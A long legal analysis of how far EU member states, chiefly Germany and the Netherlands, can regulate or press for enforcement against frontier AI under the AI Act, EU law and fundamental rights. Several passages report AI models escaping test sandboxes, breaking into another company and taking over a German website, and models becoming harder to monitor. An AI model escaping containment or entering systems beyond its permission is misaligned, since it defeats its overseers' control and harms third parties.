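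Frontier developers do most of their testing abroad, and American state law does not necessarily cover incidents there. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report that one of its models had broken into another company (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* adds that the laws in Illinois and New York would not have required a report either.

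If the Netherlands extended its testing rules to every company with Dutch customers, wherever the company runs its tests, it would again be setting a condition for selling models in the Netherlands, which the Act does not allow. Rules that applied only to tests run in the Netherlands would be much safer legally, but they would miss nearly all the important tests.

A third possibility is a rule that applies where the damage occurs. EU Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires each member state to be able to prosecute an attack on a computer in its territory, even if the attacker is abroad. If OpenAI's models had broken into a hospital in Utrecht, Dutch prosecutors could have investigated. They would have struggled to prove an offence, because Dutch and German law both require intent for computer intrusion and an accidental escape involves none. The directive sets only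 minimum rules, so a national parliament could make it a crime to let software break into other people's computers through gross negligence. An offence that covered all software, not just AI, would be less likely to be pre-empted.

Such a law would fill part of the gap, but it would apply only after the damage had occurred. Dutch police would also need American help to search a data centre in Texas.

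### Refusing to use AI

A state can also decide whether and how its own authorities use AI. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that a public authority's decision not to use an AI system, or to assess it more strictly than the Act requires, falls outside EU law.

Article 27 requires public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Gill-Pedro argues that this is only a minimum. Gill-Pedro accepts that a member state may not demand more than the Act does from the company that makes a system, but no authority has to buy the system. If an authority is free to reject a system altogether, the argument goes, it must also be free to examine it more closely first. For example, a town council could assess whether an AI spam filter might discard emails from suicidal residents, even though the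 Act requires no assessment of spam filters.

Recital 1 seems to be an obstacle, because it also mentions restrictions on the "use" of AI. Gill-Pedro responds with Keck (1993), a case about French retailers prosecuted for selling goods at a loss. The Court of Justice held that national rules on how shops sell products, unlike rules on the products themselves, do not restrict the free movement of goods if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro compares an authority's refusal to use AI to such a rule. A provider that loses a potential customer this way could not rely on free movement or on its freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Gill-Pedro also draws a comparison with a Swedish university, which may serve more vegetarian meals without consulting meat producers.

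Even under this argument, the authority may not favour domestic systems over foreign ones, and it must still meet the Act's minimum requirements if it uses a high-risk system. A complete ban on using a product also differs from one customer's refusal. In 2009, the Court treated Italy's ban on towing trailers with motorcycles as a restriction on trade, though it accepted the ban for reasons of road safety. Gill-Pedro adds that the argument's conclusion may not hold if a country's authorities coordinate their decisions in a way that partitions the market or protects local companies.

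This last limit matters most for a lawsuit against the State. A court would address its order to the State as a whole, and the State could most obviously comply by adopting a common policy for all ministries and agencies. A policy that kept AI agents away from sensitive systems, whether they came from Mistral or OpenAI, would be defensible because coordination alone does not partition a market, but a general ban on American models would be much harder to defend.

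The comparison with Keck is also imperfect. Keck concerned goods, whereas companies mostly offer frontier models as online services, to which the Court has never clearly extended the judgment. But no customer has to buy, whether or not Keck applies. Gill-Pedro does not discuss general-purpose models, but no customer has to buy them either, since Chapter V imposes duties on providers and gives them no right to a government contract.

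Refusing to use frontier models would barely slow their development, but it could limit the damage if one malfunctioned. Dutch regional water authorities, for example, operate many of the country's pumps and sluices and could decide never to give an AI agent control over them.

### Powers that need no AI rule

Most of what a state can do against a catastrophe does not require a law on AI. States have the most freedom in emergency planning. Under Article 196 TFEU, the Union may support the member states in civil protection but may not harmonise their laws. A Dutch court could therefore order the State to prepare for a pandemic caused by an engineered virus or for a long power grid failure without interfering with Chapter V. These preparations would help wherever the model came from, and even if AI was not involved. In Germany, the federal states are mainly responsible for disaster response,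 so claimants would have to sue the right government.

As part of preparedness, a member state could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, since someone who gets instructions for a virus from a chatbot still needs materials to make it. States may lose this freedom, because the Commission proposed EU rules on such screening in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act.

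The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive and its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity set minimum rules for critical infrastructure, so member states can demand more from operators of essential services. The Netherlands could, for example, require pumping stations to remain operable by hand. It should avoid framing the rule as a ban on AI, because recital 1 of the AI Act covers the use of AI systems. The Act also classes AI safety components in water and electricity supply as high-risk, as the European Commission explains. Requiring a manual override for every control system would achieve much the same and apply to all software.

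Public purchasing gives the state some influence over developers as well. A ministry buying a coding agent can ask for independent safety tests of that agent and prompt notice of incidents. For larger contracts, however, Directive 2014/24 requires authorities to treat bidders equally and to set only conditions linked to what they are buying. The ministry could not insist that OpenAI stop training an unrelated model, because the directive does not allow conditions about a supplier's general corporate policy.

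Member states could also use permits for data centres. Since 2024, Dutch planning rules have allowed data centres of more than ten hectares that draw 70 megawatts or more only in two areas in the north. The reasons were land and electricity use, and the Act does not affect such rules. A permit that limited the size of the models trained in the building would be closer to the Act's subject matter, though it would still concern development on Dutch soil and not sales. Neither kind of permit would do much to reduce the global danger, because developers can train their models in other countries.

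General tort law also remains available for later claims against companies. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025, which left liability for negligence largely to the member states. On strict liability for defective products, however, the new Product Liability Directive permits neither stricter nor looser national rules. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. It exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market, so it could be useless for claims over a model that escaped during testing.

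### Free movement and proportionality

A national measure outside the AI Act must still comply with the rest of EU law. Article 56 TFEU protects the freedom to provide services between member states. A company established only in California cannot rely on it, but the Dublin subsidiary through which OpenAI serves its European customers can.

The E-Commerce Directive also protects online services by leaving their regulation mainly to the member state where the provider is established. Austria tried to impose general duties on large communication platforms, including ones based in Ireland. In Google Ireland (2023), the Court of Justice held that a state may depart from the directive only by acting against a particular service, not through general rules for a whole category. The Netherlands would need a ground such as public security to restrict a chatbot run from Dublin, and would normally have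 to ask Ireland to act and then notify the Commission before imposing the restriction. In urgent cases it could skip the request and notification but would have to explain the urgency afterwards.

A restriction that is possible in principle must also be proportionate, meaning that it must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it and go no further than necessary. Member states may choose different levels of protection. In Omega (2004), the Court let the German city of Bonn prohibit a laser game that simulated killing people, because the game violated human dignity as the German constitution protects it. The Court allowed the ban even though the game was legal in the United Kingdom, where the equipment came from.

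Protecting people's lives is at least as important an aim, so a dispute over AI would probably depend on the evidence. In a 2003 case about Danish restrictions on foods with added vitamins, the Court accepted that a state may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Denmark lost because it had not assessed the danger of each product in enough detail. After July 2026, a state would find it easier to show that a model can escape from a test environment and break into other computers. It would still have to explain why its measure would help.

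## The Commission's sole power to enforce the rules for models

A Dutch court that cannot order a licence might at least order the State to make sure OpenAI and Anthropic comply with existing EU rules, but the State cannot enforce those rules itself. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. If a Dutch authority discovered that a provider had hidden alarming test results, it could not fine the company under Chapter V or take the model off the Dutch market.

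The lawmakers wanted to pool expertise at Union level. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that a single enforcer also avoids a problem seen with the EU's data protection law. National authorities enforce that law, and critics accuse some of them of lacking staff and applying it inconsistently. With a single enforcer, however, nobody can step in if the Commission does too little.

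### From information requests to withdrawal

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

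The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider for three kinds of measures. First, it can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. This clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Second, the Commission can request mitigation measures against a systemic risk, but only after it has evaluated the model and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Third, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This does not require an evaluation first, and the measure only has to be necessary and appropriate.

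These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a breach of Chapter V directly, including Article 55, and refusing to answer an information request is enough for a fine on its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

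The articles provide that the Commission "may" use these powers, and none of them obliges it to evaluate or restrict a model or to fine its provider. The Commission can also accept commitments from a provider, make them binding and close the matter.

### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The 2026 amendment did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101. It did change who supervises AI systems, according to the official text published by the Future of Life Institute. Normally, a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country, supervises these systems. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the model it runs on, as with ChatGPT. The AI Office also takes over supervision of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

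The original Act gave the AI Office powers over systems built by the model's own provider. The Omnibus made those powers exclusive and extended them to corporate groups and large platforms. National authorities still supervise systems that other companies build, such as a recruitment tool that a Utrecht firm builds on an OpenAI model. They also supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, no matter who builds them. If OpenAI sold a system that controlled part of the Dutch water supply, the Dutch authority would supervise it. The main duties for such high-risk systems, however, do not apply until December 2027.

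### The record since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but that she did not name the recipients.

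The AI Office called the requests "simple". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which applies to models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, so a provider would take a risk by not answering.

After the Hugging Face incident, the Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report of another, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Three days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously spoken of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

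By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions are often dated to November, when more of their content became public. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

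The Commission has not confirmed that it will open formal investigations. In early December, it told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, then, it has not gone beyond requesting information under Article 91.

Four months is too short to prove neglect. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A Dutch judge deciding in 2027 whether the State could safely rely on the Commission would want to know whether it had opened investigations and whether it had tested any models itself.

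The AI Office's staffing gives claimants a better argument. Just before enforcement began, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A few days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported 38 additional staff, though the two figures may describe different groups. Either number is far below the 160 that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a provision on "adequate resources" for the AI Office but made it subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

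Pour Demain also co-signed an open letter to EU leaders with The Future Society, CeSIA, Dutch MEP Reinier van Lanschot and German MEP Lukas Sieper. According to Uuk, the signatories ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

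Regnier had given the Commission's general answer to such criticism in September, saying that the Act "is fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission stood ready to take all necessary steps. Both confirmed that the Commission has enforcement powers, which the letter does not dispute, but neither explained when it would use the stronger ones.

### What a member state can set in motion

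National governments and authorities have several ways to press the Commission, though most of them oblige it to do very little.

| Step | Who can take it | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for action on a model, Article 88(2) | Market surveillance authority | Nothing specific, and it has no deadline |
| Request for action on a system that the AI Office supervises, Article 75(2a) | Market surveillance authority | Take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months |
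| Advice from the AI Board | The member states' representatives, acting together | Consider the advice |
| Complaint about a model, Article 89(2) | Anyone who builds an AI system on that model | Nothing specific |
| Alert about a model, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Inform the AI Board before it uses its powers in response |

A market surveillance authority can make a request about a model only if the request is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. Those tasks mostly concern AI systems, so the authority would need to connect its request to one, such as a Dutch hospital's diagnostic tool that runs on the model. A general fear of catastrophe would probably not be enough.

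The Omnibus introduced the four-month deadline only for requests about systems. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions it suspects the company of infringing. Since OpenAI provides both ChatGPT and the underlying model, an authority could try to include a breach of Chapter V in a request about ChatGPT. The AI Office could reply that the powers under this procedure cover systems, and that the authority should use Article 88 for the model.

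An authority can also send its findings to the Commission. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority's findings on election advice from chatbots reached the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the findings could lead to scrutiny of three companies under the rules for models. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

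Fewer people have a formal right to complain about a model than about an AI system. Anyone can use the AI Office's online tool to report the provider of a system that the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The complaints channel for models is open to those who build their own systems on them, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and whistleblowers have a separate tool. A Rotterdam resident who is merely worried about a model can use neither. But the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a Dutch ministry that built an assistant on an OpenAI model could complain in its own name. It would have to set out the facts and explain which provisions OpenAI had infringed.

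The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Its members may not take instructions, so a government cannot order an alert, but it can give them evidence. If a Dutch or German security agency tested a model and found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the agency could send the results to the panel even though it has no power over the provider.

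A government can raise the subject and look for allies on the AI Board, where each member state has one representative. The Board advises the Commission but cannot instruct it. It has some influence over the code of practice, because the Commission must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion when assessing whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March.

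### Which of these steps a court could order

An order to use these channels would not conflict with the Commission's exclusive powers, because the Act itself provides the channels. It is unclear how precise the order could be.

The most realistic order would require the State to pass on evidence it already holds. If a Dutch agency knew that a model was dangerous and kept this from the AI Office, the State would have little defence beyond the need to protect secret sources, and it could protect them by sending a summary.

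An order to make a formal request is harder to obtain. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to work independently, so a court should not order a minister to dictate the request to them. It could instead review an authority's own refusal to make the request. If a German authority has used its discretion wrongly, an administrative court can order it to decide again in line with the court's view of the law. Claimants would first have to show that the rule they rely on protects them personally, which is doubtful for a provision about cooperation between authorities. The court could order the authority to make a particular request only if the evidence was so strong that any other decision would be unlawful.

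The government has more freedom on the AI Board. A court could perhaps order the government to put catastrophic risk on the Board's agenda, but it would go too far if it prescribed the Dutch representative's position in negotiations with 26 other countries. A Dutch court could also follow Urgenda and order the State to do what it can to secure enforcement, while letting the State choose how. But that order would have no measurable goal like the 25% emissions cut in Urgenda, so the State might comply by doing very little, such as writing one letter.

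Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered something similar in 2020, in a case on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It held that the German government and parliament had to work towards having the bank properly assess whether the programme was proportionate. The bank supplied further documents, and parliament accepted them. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany over the judgment and closed them in 2021 after the government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

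That judgment shows that a national court can order its own government to press an independent EU institution. But the German court had found that the central bank exceeded its powers, whereas AI claimants would object that the Commission uses its powers too little. That is a much weaker reason for a national court to intervene.

### Why a national court cannot order the Commission to act

The clearest authority is a 1996 case in which T. Port, a German fruit importer, wanted a larger banana import quota because of hardship. The Commission had not adopted rules for such cases, and a German court asked whether it could grant the company provisional relief until the Commission acted. The Court of Justice held that it could not, because only the EU courts can review an institution's failure to act. A national court also cannot use a preliminary reference to ask whether such a failure has occurred.

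The same reasoning would rule out an order to open an investigation of OpenAI or to withdraw a model. The Dutch State could not bring about either outcome even if a court ordered it to, because Article 17 TEU forbids the Commission to take instructions from any government.

The Omnibus leaves national judges a small role when the AI Office inspects a company over an AI system. If national law requires judicial authorisation, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. But the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary, and only the Court of Justice may rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

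### Annulment and the Plaumann test

Claimants could try to sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg themselves. Article 263 TFEU lets them seek to annul acts of the EU institutions, usually within two months. If an act is not addressed to them, they must generally show that it concerns them directly and individually.

Plaumann (1963) defined individual concern. The Commission had refused Germany's request to lower the import duty on clementines from 13% to 10%, and Plaumann, a clementine importer, challenged the refusal. The Court held that an act concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of attributes or circumstances that distinguish them from everyone else, just as an addressee is distinguished. Anyone could start importing clementines, so Plaumann's action was inadmissible.

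Climate claimants met the same obstacle in Carvalho. Families from five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of young Sami from Sweden, challenged the EU's target of cutting emissions by 40% by 2030. They argued that the target was too weak to protect their fundamental rights and that climate change affects each person differently, for instance through drought on a farm in Portugal or melting snow in reindeer-herding areas. The Court of Justice rejected their appeal on 25 March 2021. It held that neither different effects on different people nor an alleged breach of fundamental rights creates individual concern, because otherwise almost anyone could challenge EU legislation.

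A suit over AI would probably fail for the same reason. An engineered pandemic would threaten everybody, and the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any of them to show that it affects them differently from the rest. In Urgenda, by contrast, the threat to the whole population helped to establish the State's duty. The deadlines for a challenge have also passed, in 2024 for the AI Act itself and in October 2026 for the Omnibus.

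Article 263 also has an exception for certain non-legislative rules that need no further implementation. If the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, for example, claimants might not have to show individual concern. They would still have to show direct concern, meaning the change directly alters their legal position. The change would alter the companies' duties, but it would affect the residents only by increasing their risk.

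An EU regulation gives environmental groups an additional right to ask an institution to review its own administrative acts under environmental law, and to go to court if it refuses. Groups concerned about AI have no equivalent right.

Providers do not face these hurdles when they challenge a Commission decision addressed to them. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect companies to contest the classification of their models as systemic-risk models and warn that wealthy ones could use lawsuits to delay the stricter rules. OpenAI could thus challenge enforcement it considers too harsh, but the people at risk could hardly ever go to court because they find it too lenient.

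### Failure to act

Article 265 TFEU allows a claimant to sue an EU institution that unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. A clear refusal counts as defining a position, so the Commission can usually end the procedure by answering.

Private claimants must also show that the institution failed to adopt an act that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. A decision to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra would be addressed to OpenAI, so residents would again have to meet the Plaumann test for individual concern.

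Member states do not have to pass that test in either type of action, and they have won such cases. An EU regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to set criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline. Sweden sued, with support from the Netherlands and others, and in 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act.

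Articles 91 to 93 contain no clear duty or deadline of the kind Sweden could rely on, and the Court of Justice does not compel the Commission to use a discretionary power. In Star Fruit (1989), it held that a Belgian banana trader could not force the Commission to bring infringement proceedings against France. The Netherlands would probably lose an action over the Commission's decision not to evaluate or withdraw a model, unless it could show that the refusal exceeded the Commission's wide discretion.

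A Dutch court would therefore have little reason to order the State to bring such an action, and courts tend to leave the decision to sue an EU institution to the government anyway. The new four-month deadline is the exception closest to Sweden's case. If the AI Office ignored a valid Dutch request about ChatGPT, the State could sue with good prospects, but if it won, the AI Office would only have to say whether it intends to act and, if not, why.

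## Which fundamental rights a national court can apply

Residents who fear a catastrophe from AI can rarely sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg, so they would have to go to a German or Dutch court. That court could apply rights from the national constitution, the ECHR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Charter always binds the EU institutions, and it binds member states when they implement EU law.

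The Basic Law, the ECHR and the Charter all protect life. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has the final say on what the Basic Law means, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on the ECHR, and the Court of Justice on the Charter. A national judge therefore has the least freedom under the Charter to demand more of the state than the AI Act does.

### Solange II

In the late 1960s, a German company lost a deposit because it had not exported all the maize meal its licence covered. It argued that the European deposit rules violated its fundamental rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974) allowed German courts to bring such rules before it as long as ("solange") European law had no catalogue of rights comparable to the Basic Law's.

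Twelve years later, in its *Solange II* decision (1986), the Federal Constitutional Court reversed the condition. Since then, it has not reviewed European legislation against the Basic Law as long as European law generally protects fundamental rights to an essentially equivalent standard. It now assesses that protection mainly by the Charter, which it assumes meets the standard. A claimant who disagrees must show that EU protection of the right in question has declined in general. A claimant in an AI case would therefore have to show that EU law no longer adequately protects life, not just that Chapter V of the AI Act is weak.

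The 1986 decision also helps claimants because it recognised the Court of Justice as a "statutory court", to which the Basic Law guarantees everyone access. If a German court of last instance refuses without a tenable reason to refer an open question of EU law, the losing party can therefore bring a constitutional complaint. The labour law institute HSI (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights also requires national courts to give reasons for refusing to refer a question.

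### The two Right to be Forgotten rulings

Until 2019, the Constitutional Court left the review of fundamental rights to the other German courts and the Court of Justice in cases that EU law fully determined. It changed this approach on 6 November 2019 in two rulings about old information on the internet.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019) concerned a man convicted of murdering two people on a yacht in 1981. Years after his release, searches for his name still returned articles about the case in the online archive of the magazine Der Spiegel. EU data protection law lets member states make their own exceptions for journalism, so Germany could decide how to balance privacy against press freedom.

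Where EU law leaves states room for different national rules, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies the Basic Law first. It presumes that EU lawmakers who leave this room also accept differences in the protection of fundamental rights, and that the Basic Law provides the protection the Charter requires. Only specific evidence can rebut these presumptions. A general reference to the Charter in EU legislation is not enough, so the reference in Article 1 of the AI Act would not displace the Basic Law.

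In *Right to be forgotten II* (2019), a manager wanted Google to stop linking her name to a television report about the "dirty tricks" of employers. The Federal Constitutional Court applied the Charter instead of the Basic Law and ruled against her. EU law fully harmonises the rules that applied, since the exceptions for journalism do not cover search engines. The court reasoned that these rules would not remain uniform if every member state applied its own constitution to them. Where the meaning of a Charter right is unclear, the court must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

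*Backlash against the Court of Justice of the EU* (2020) describes the German Federal Constitutional Court's first use of EU fundamental rights as its standard of review. The court has continued to use them. In 2026, for example, it temporarily halted an extradition to Romania in a case involving Article 4 of the EU Charter, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment (*Einstweilige Anordnung im Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren*, 2026).

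The Federal Constitutional Court decides which catalogue applies by looking at the specific provisions that govern the case, not at the area of law as a whole. The type of instrument does not decide the question, because a regulation can leave states discretion on some points and a directive can leave them none. Nor does vague wording, which may be meant to let states make different value judgements or only to help authorities apply a uniform rule to varied facts.

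The court's other eight-judge chamber, the Second Senate, adopted the same test in its *Order of the Second Senate of 27 April 2021* (2021). A drug maker had complained that German authorities used its data on a veterinary medicine to approve a competitor's product. The judges did not have to decide which catalogue of rights applied, because the complaint failed under both. They said that the choice usually makes no difference to the outcome.

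The choice could matter for AI companies, however. Among companies, the Basic Law protects only those based in the EU, while the Charter also protects those based elsewhere. If OpenAI's American parent company challenged a German measure, it could invoke the freedom to conduct a business under the Charter but not the corresponding right under the Basic Law.

### Why Neubauer passed the test

The German government defended its climate statute partly as a way of meeting EU obligations under the Effort Sharing Regulation, which gives each member state an emissions target. In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the statute might implement EU law in some respects. But EU law did not fully determine the challenged provisions. Parliament itself had chosen the 55% target and the yearly amounts for each sector, so the court could review them against the Basic Law.

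Some complainants also objected that Germany could transfer emission allowances to other member states, which came closer to the problem AI claimants would face. The statute merely left in place an article of the EU regulation that permits such transfers, and the court noted that it cannot in principle review EU law. It did not have to decide the point because the complainants had not explained their objection in enough detail.

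A complaint that Germany has no licensing law for frontier models would probably fail at this stage. Chapter V of the AI Act very likely prevents Germany from adopting such a law, so parliament has made no choice that the court could review, and the complaint would in effect be against the Act itself. The complainants could not easily rely on the Charter instead, since it binds member states only when they implement EU law, and passing no law because EU law forbids one hardly counts as implementing it.

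If Chapter V left authorisation to the member states, Germany could again require a licence. The Basic Law would then apply and oblige Germany to consider whether its population needs the protection of a licence requirement, although parliament would still have wide leeway in deciding how to protect people.

Which rights apply also depends on what the complainants ask for. The Basic Law governs a complaint about poor preparation for an engineered pandemic, because the Union may not harmonise national civil protection laws. The answer is less clear if they challenge a German authority's refusal to ask the Commission to act on a model under Article 88 of the AI Act. The authority has discretion, but that discretion seems to serve a uniform system of supervision rather than national differences, so the court would probably apply the Charter.

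German complainants do have one advantage over those who sue in Luxembourg. A person can bring a constitutional complaint over a danger that affects almost everyone in the same way, as long as it also affects that person's own rights. Neubauer expressly distinguished the German rules on standing from the Plaumann test.

### The reserves of the German court

Even while the Solange II condition is met, the Constitutional Court can still examine whether an EU act exceeds the powers the member states gave the Union, called ultra vires review. It can also examine whether EU law violates Germany's constitutional identity.

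Ultra vires challenges are easy to bring but hard to win. The French Sénat's *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law* explains that almost any German citizen can rely on the right to vote to ask the Constitutional Court to examine further steps in European integration, on the reasoning that an election loses its value if parliament gives away powers it may not transfer. But since its 2010 Honeywell decision, the court has upheld such challenges only if the Union manifestly exceeded its powers in a way that significantly shifts the balance of power away from the member states. The Court of Justice must also have had a chance to rule first. The Constitutional Court found these conditions met in the 2020 case on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

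A second such finding is unlikely for the AI Act. It is debatable whether the power to regulate the internal market supports everything in the Act, but a debatable legal basis is not a manifest excess of power. Chapter V also regulates products that companies sell across the Union. A successful challenge would help claimants because German authorities could no longer apply the challenged provisions, and parliament could replace them with national law. The Commission would almost certainly bring infringement proceedings against Germany.

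Identity review protects the principles that even a constitutional amendment cannot change under Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, such as human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) developed this review in its judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. In 2015, it used identity review to stop the extradition of a man whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence. He might not have received a new hearing of the evidence in Italy, and the judges found that punishing him without proper proof of guilt would threaten his dignity.

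Claimants in AI cases could argue that a state violates human dignity if it accepts a risk to the survival of its whole population. But according to the 2021 order, identity review is unlikely to apply where the Charter already spells out the right in question, and the Charter protects both life and dignity.

They would also need a convincing account of the danger. In Neubauer, the court recognised that the state must protect people from environmental harm "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", a phrase from a 2010 decision. In that case, a woman feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court rejected her complaint because she had not plausibly explained how this could happen and relied on a general mistrust of established physics. AI claimants have better evidence, including warnings from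 leading researchers and models that have escaped from test environments, but they would still have to explain how such incidents could lead to a catastrophe.

Recent case law makes a conflict with the Court of Justice less likely. In Egenberger, a Protestant employer had rejected a job applicant who belonged to no church, and the Federal Labour Court awarded her compensation after a ruling from the Court of Justice. According to Verfassungsblog, the employer asked the Constitutional Court to disregard that ruling as ultra vires and contrary to constitutional identity. On 29 September 2025, the Constitutional Court set aside the Labour Court's judgment (EuGRZ 2025) but avoided a direct conflict with the Court of Justice.

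The judges also examined whether the EU standard fell short of the minimum that Solange II requires, which Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025) describes as surprising. The Solange II reserve is therefore still relevant. However, Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025) reads the decision as a turn towards a more EU-friendly approach.

### The Dutch route through the ECHR

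Dutch courts have no comparable power. Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution forbids them to review whether Acts of Parliament and treaties are constitutional. In 1989, the Supreme Court considered that a law cutting students' existing entitlements violated legal certainty, but it still had to apply the law.

Dutch courts can review statutes against treaties, although Article 120 bars them from reviewing statutes against the constitution. Under Article 93, treaty provisions that are clear enough to apply directly to people become binding once published. Article 94 prohibits courts from applying a statute that conflicts with such a provision. A Dutch judge therefore cannot refuse to apply a surveillance law because it violates the constitutional right to privacy, but can if it violates Article 8 ECHR. This is why Urgenda relied on the ECHR, and a claimant in an AI case would do the same.

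Dutch courts can review obligations under one treaty against another, as Besselink (2022) points out in *The National and EU Targets for Reduction of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Infringe*. In one case, an American soldier stationed in the Netherlands had confessed to killing his wife, and a NATO agreement required the Dutch authorities to hand him over to the United States Army. Because he might have faced the death penalty, the Dutch Supreme Court weighed that obligation against Article 3 ECHR, which prohibits inhuman treatment, and gave priority to the ECHR.

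Besselink thinks the same reasoning can apply to obligations under the EU treaties. A Dutch court would then refuse to apply EU law that violated the ECHR. But the Supreme Court's precedents all concern Article 3 of the ECHR, which allows no exceptions, and the Court of Justice does not accept that a national constitution can limit the primacy of EU law in this way.

### The Bosphorus presumption

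If a Dutch court rejects the claim because EU law forbids a national licence, the European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint against the Netherlands, but not against the EU, which is not a party to the ECHR. The Court may, however, presume that the Netherlands complied with the ECHR.

This presumption comes from Bosphorus (2005). Ireland had impounded an aircraft that the Turkish airline Bosphorus leased from the Yugoslav national airline, because an EU regulation implementing UN sanctions required it. The Strasbourg court held that EU law protects fundamental rights in a way equivalent to the ECHR. The court therefore presumes that a state respects the ECHR when it does no more than carry out its EU obligations.

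The presumption applies only if the state had no choice. In M.S.S. (2011), Belgium had returned an Afghan asylum seeker to Greece under EU rules on which country must examine an asylum claim. Those rules allowed Belgium to examine the claim itself, so the presumption did not protect Belgium. The state must also normally have used the EU's system of judicial review. In Michaud (2012), a case about lawyers' duties to report money laundering, the court refused to apply the presumption partly because France's highest administrative court had not asked the Court of Justice about the fundamental rights involved.

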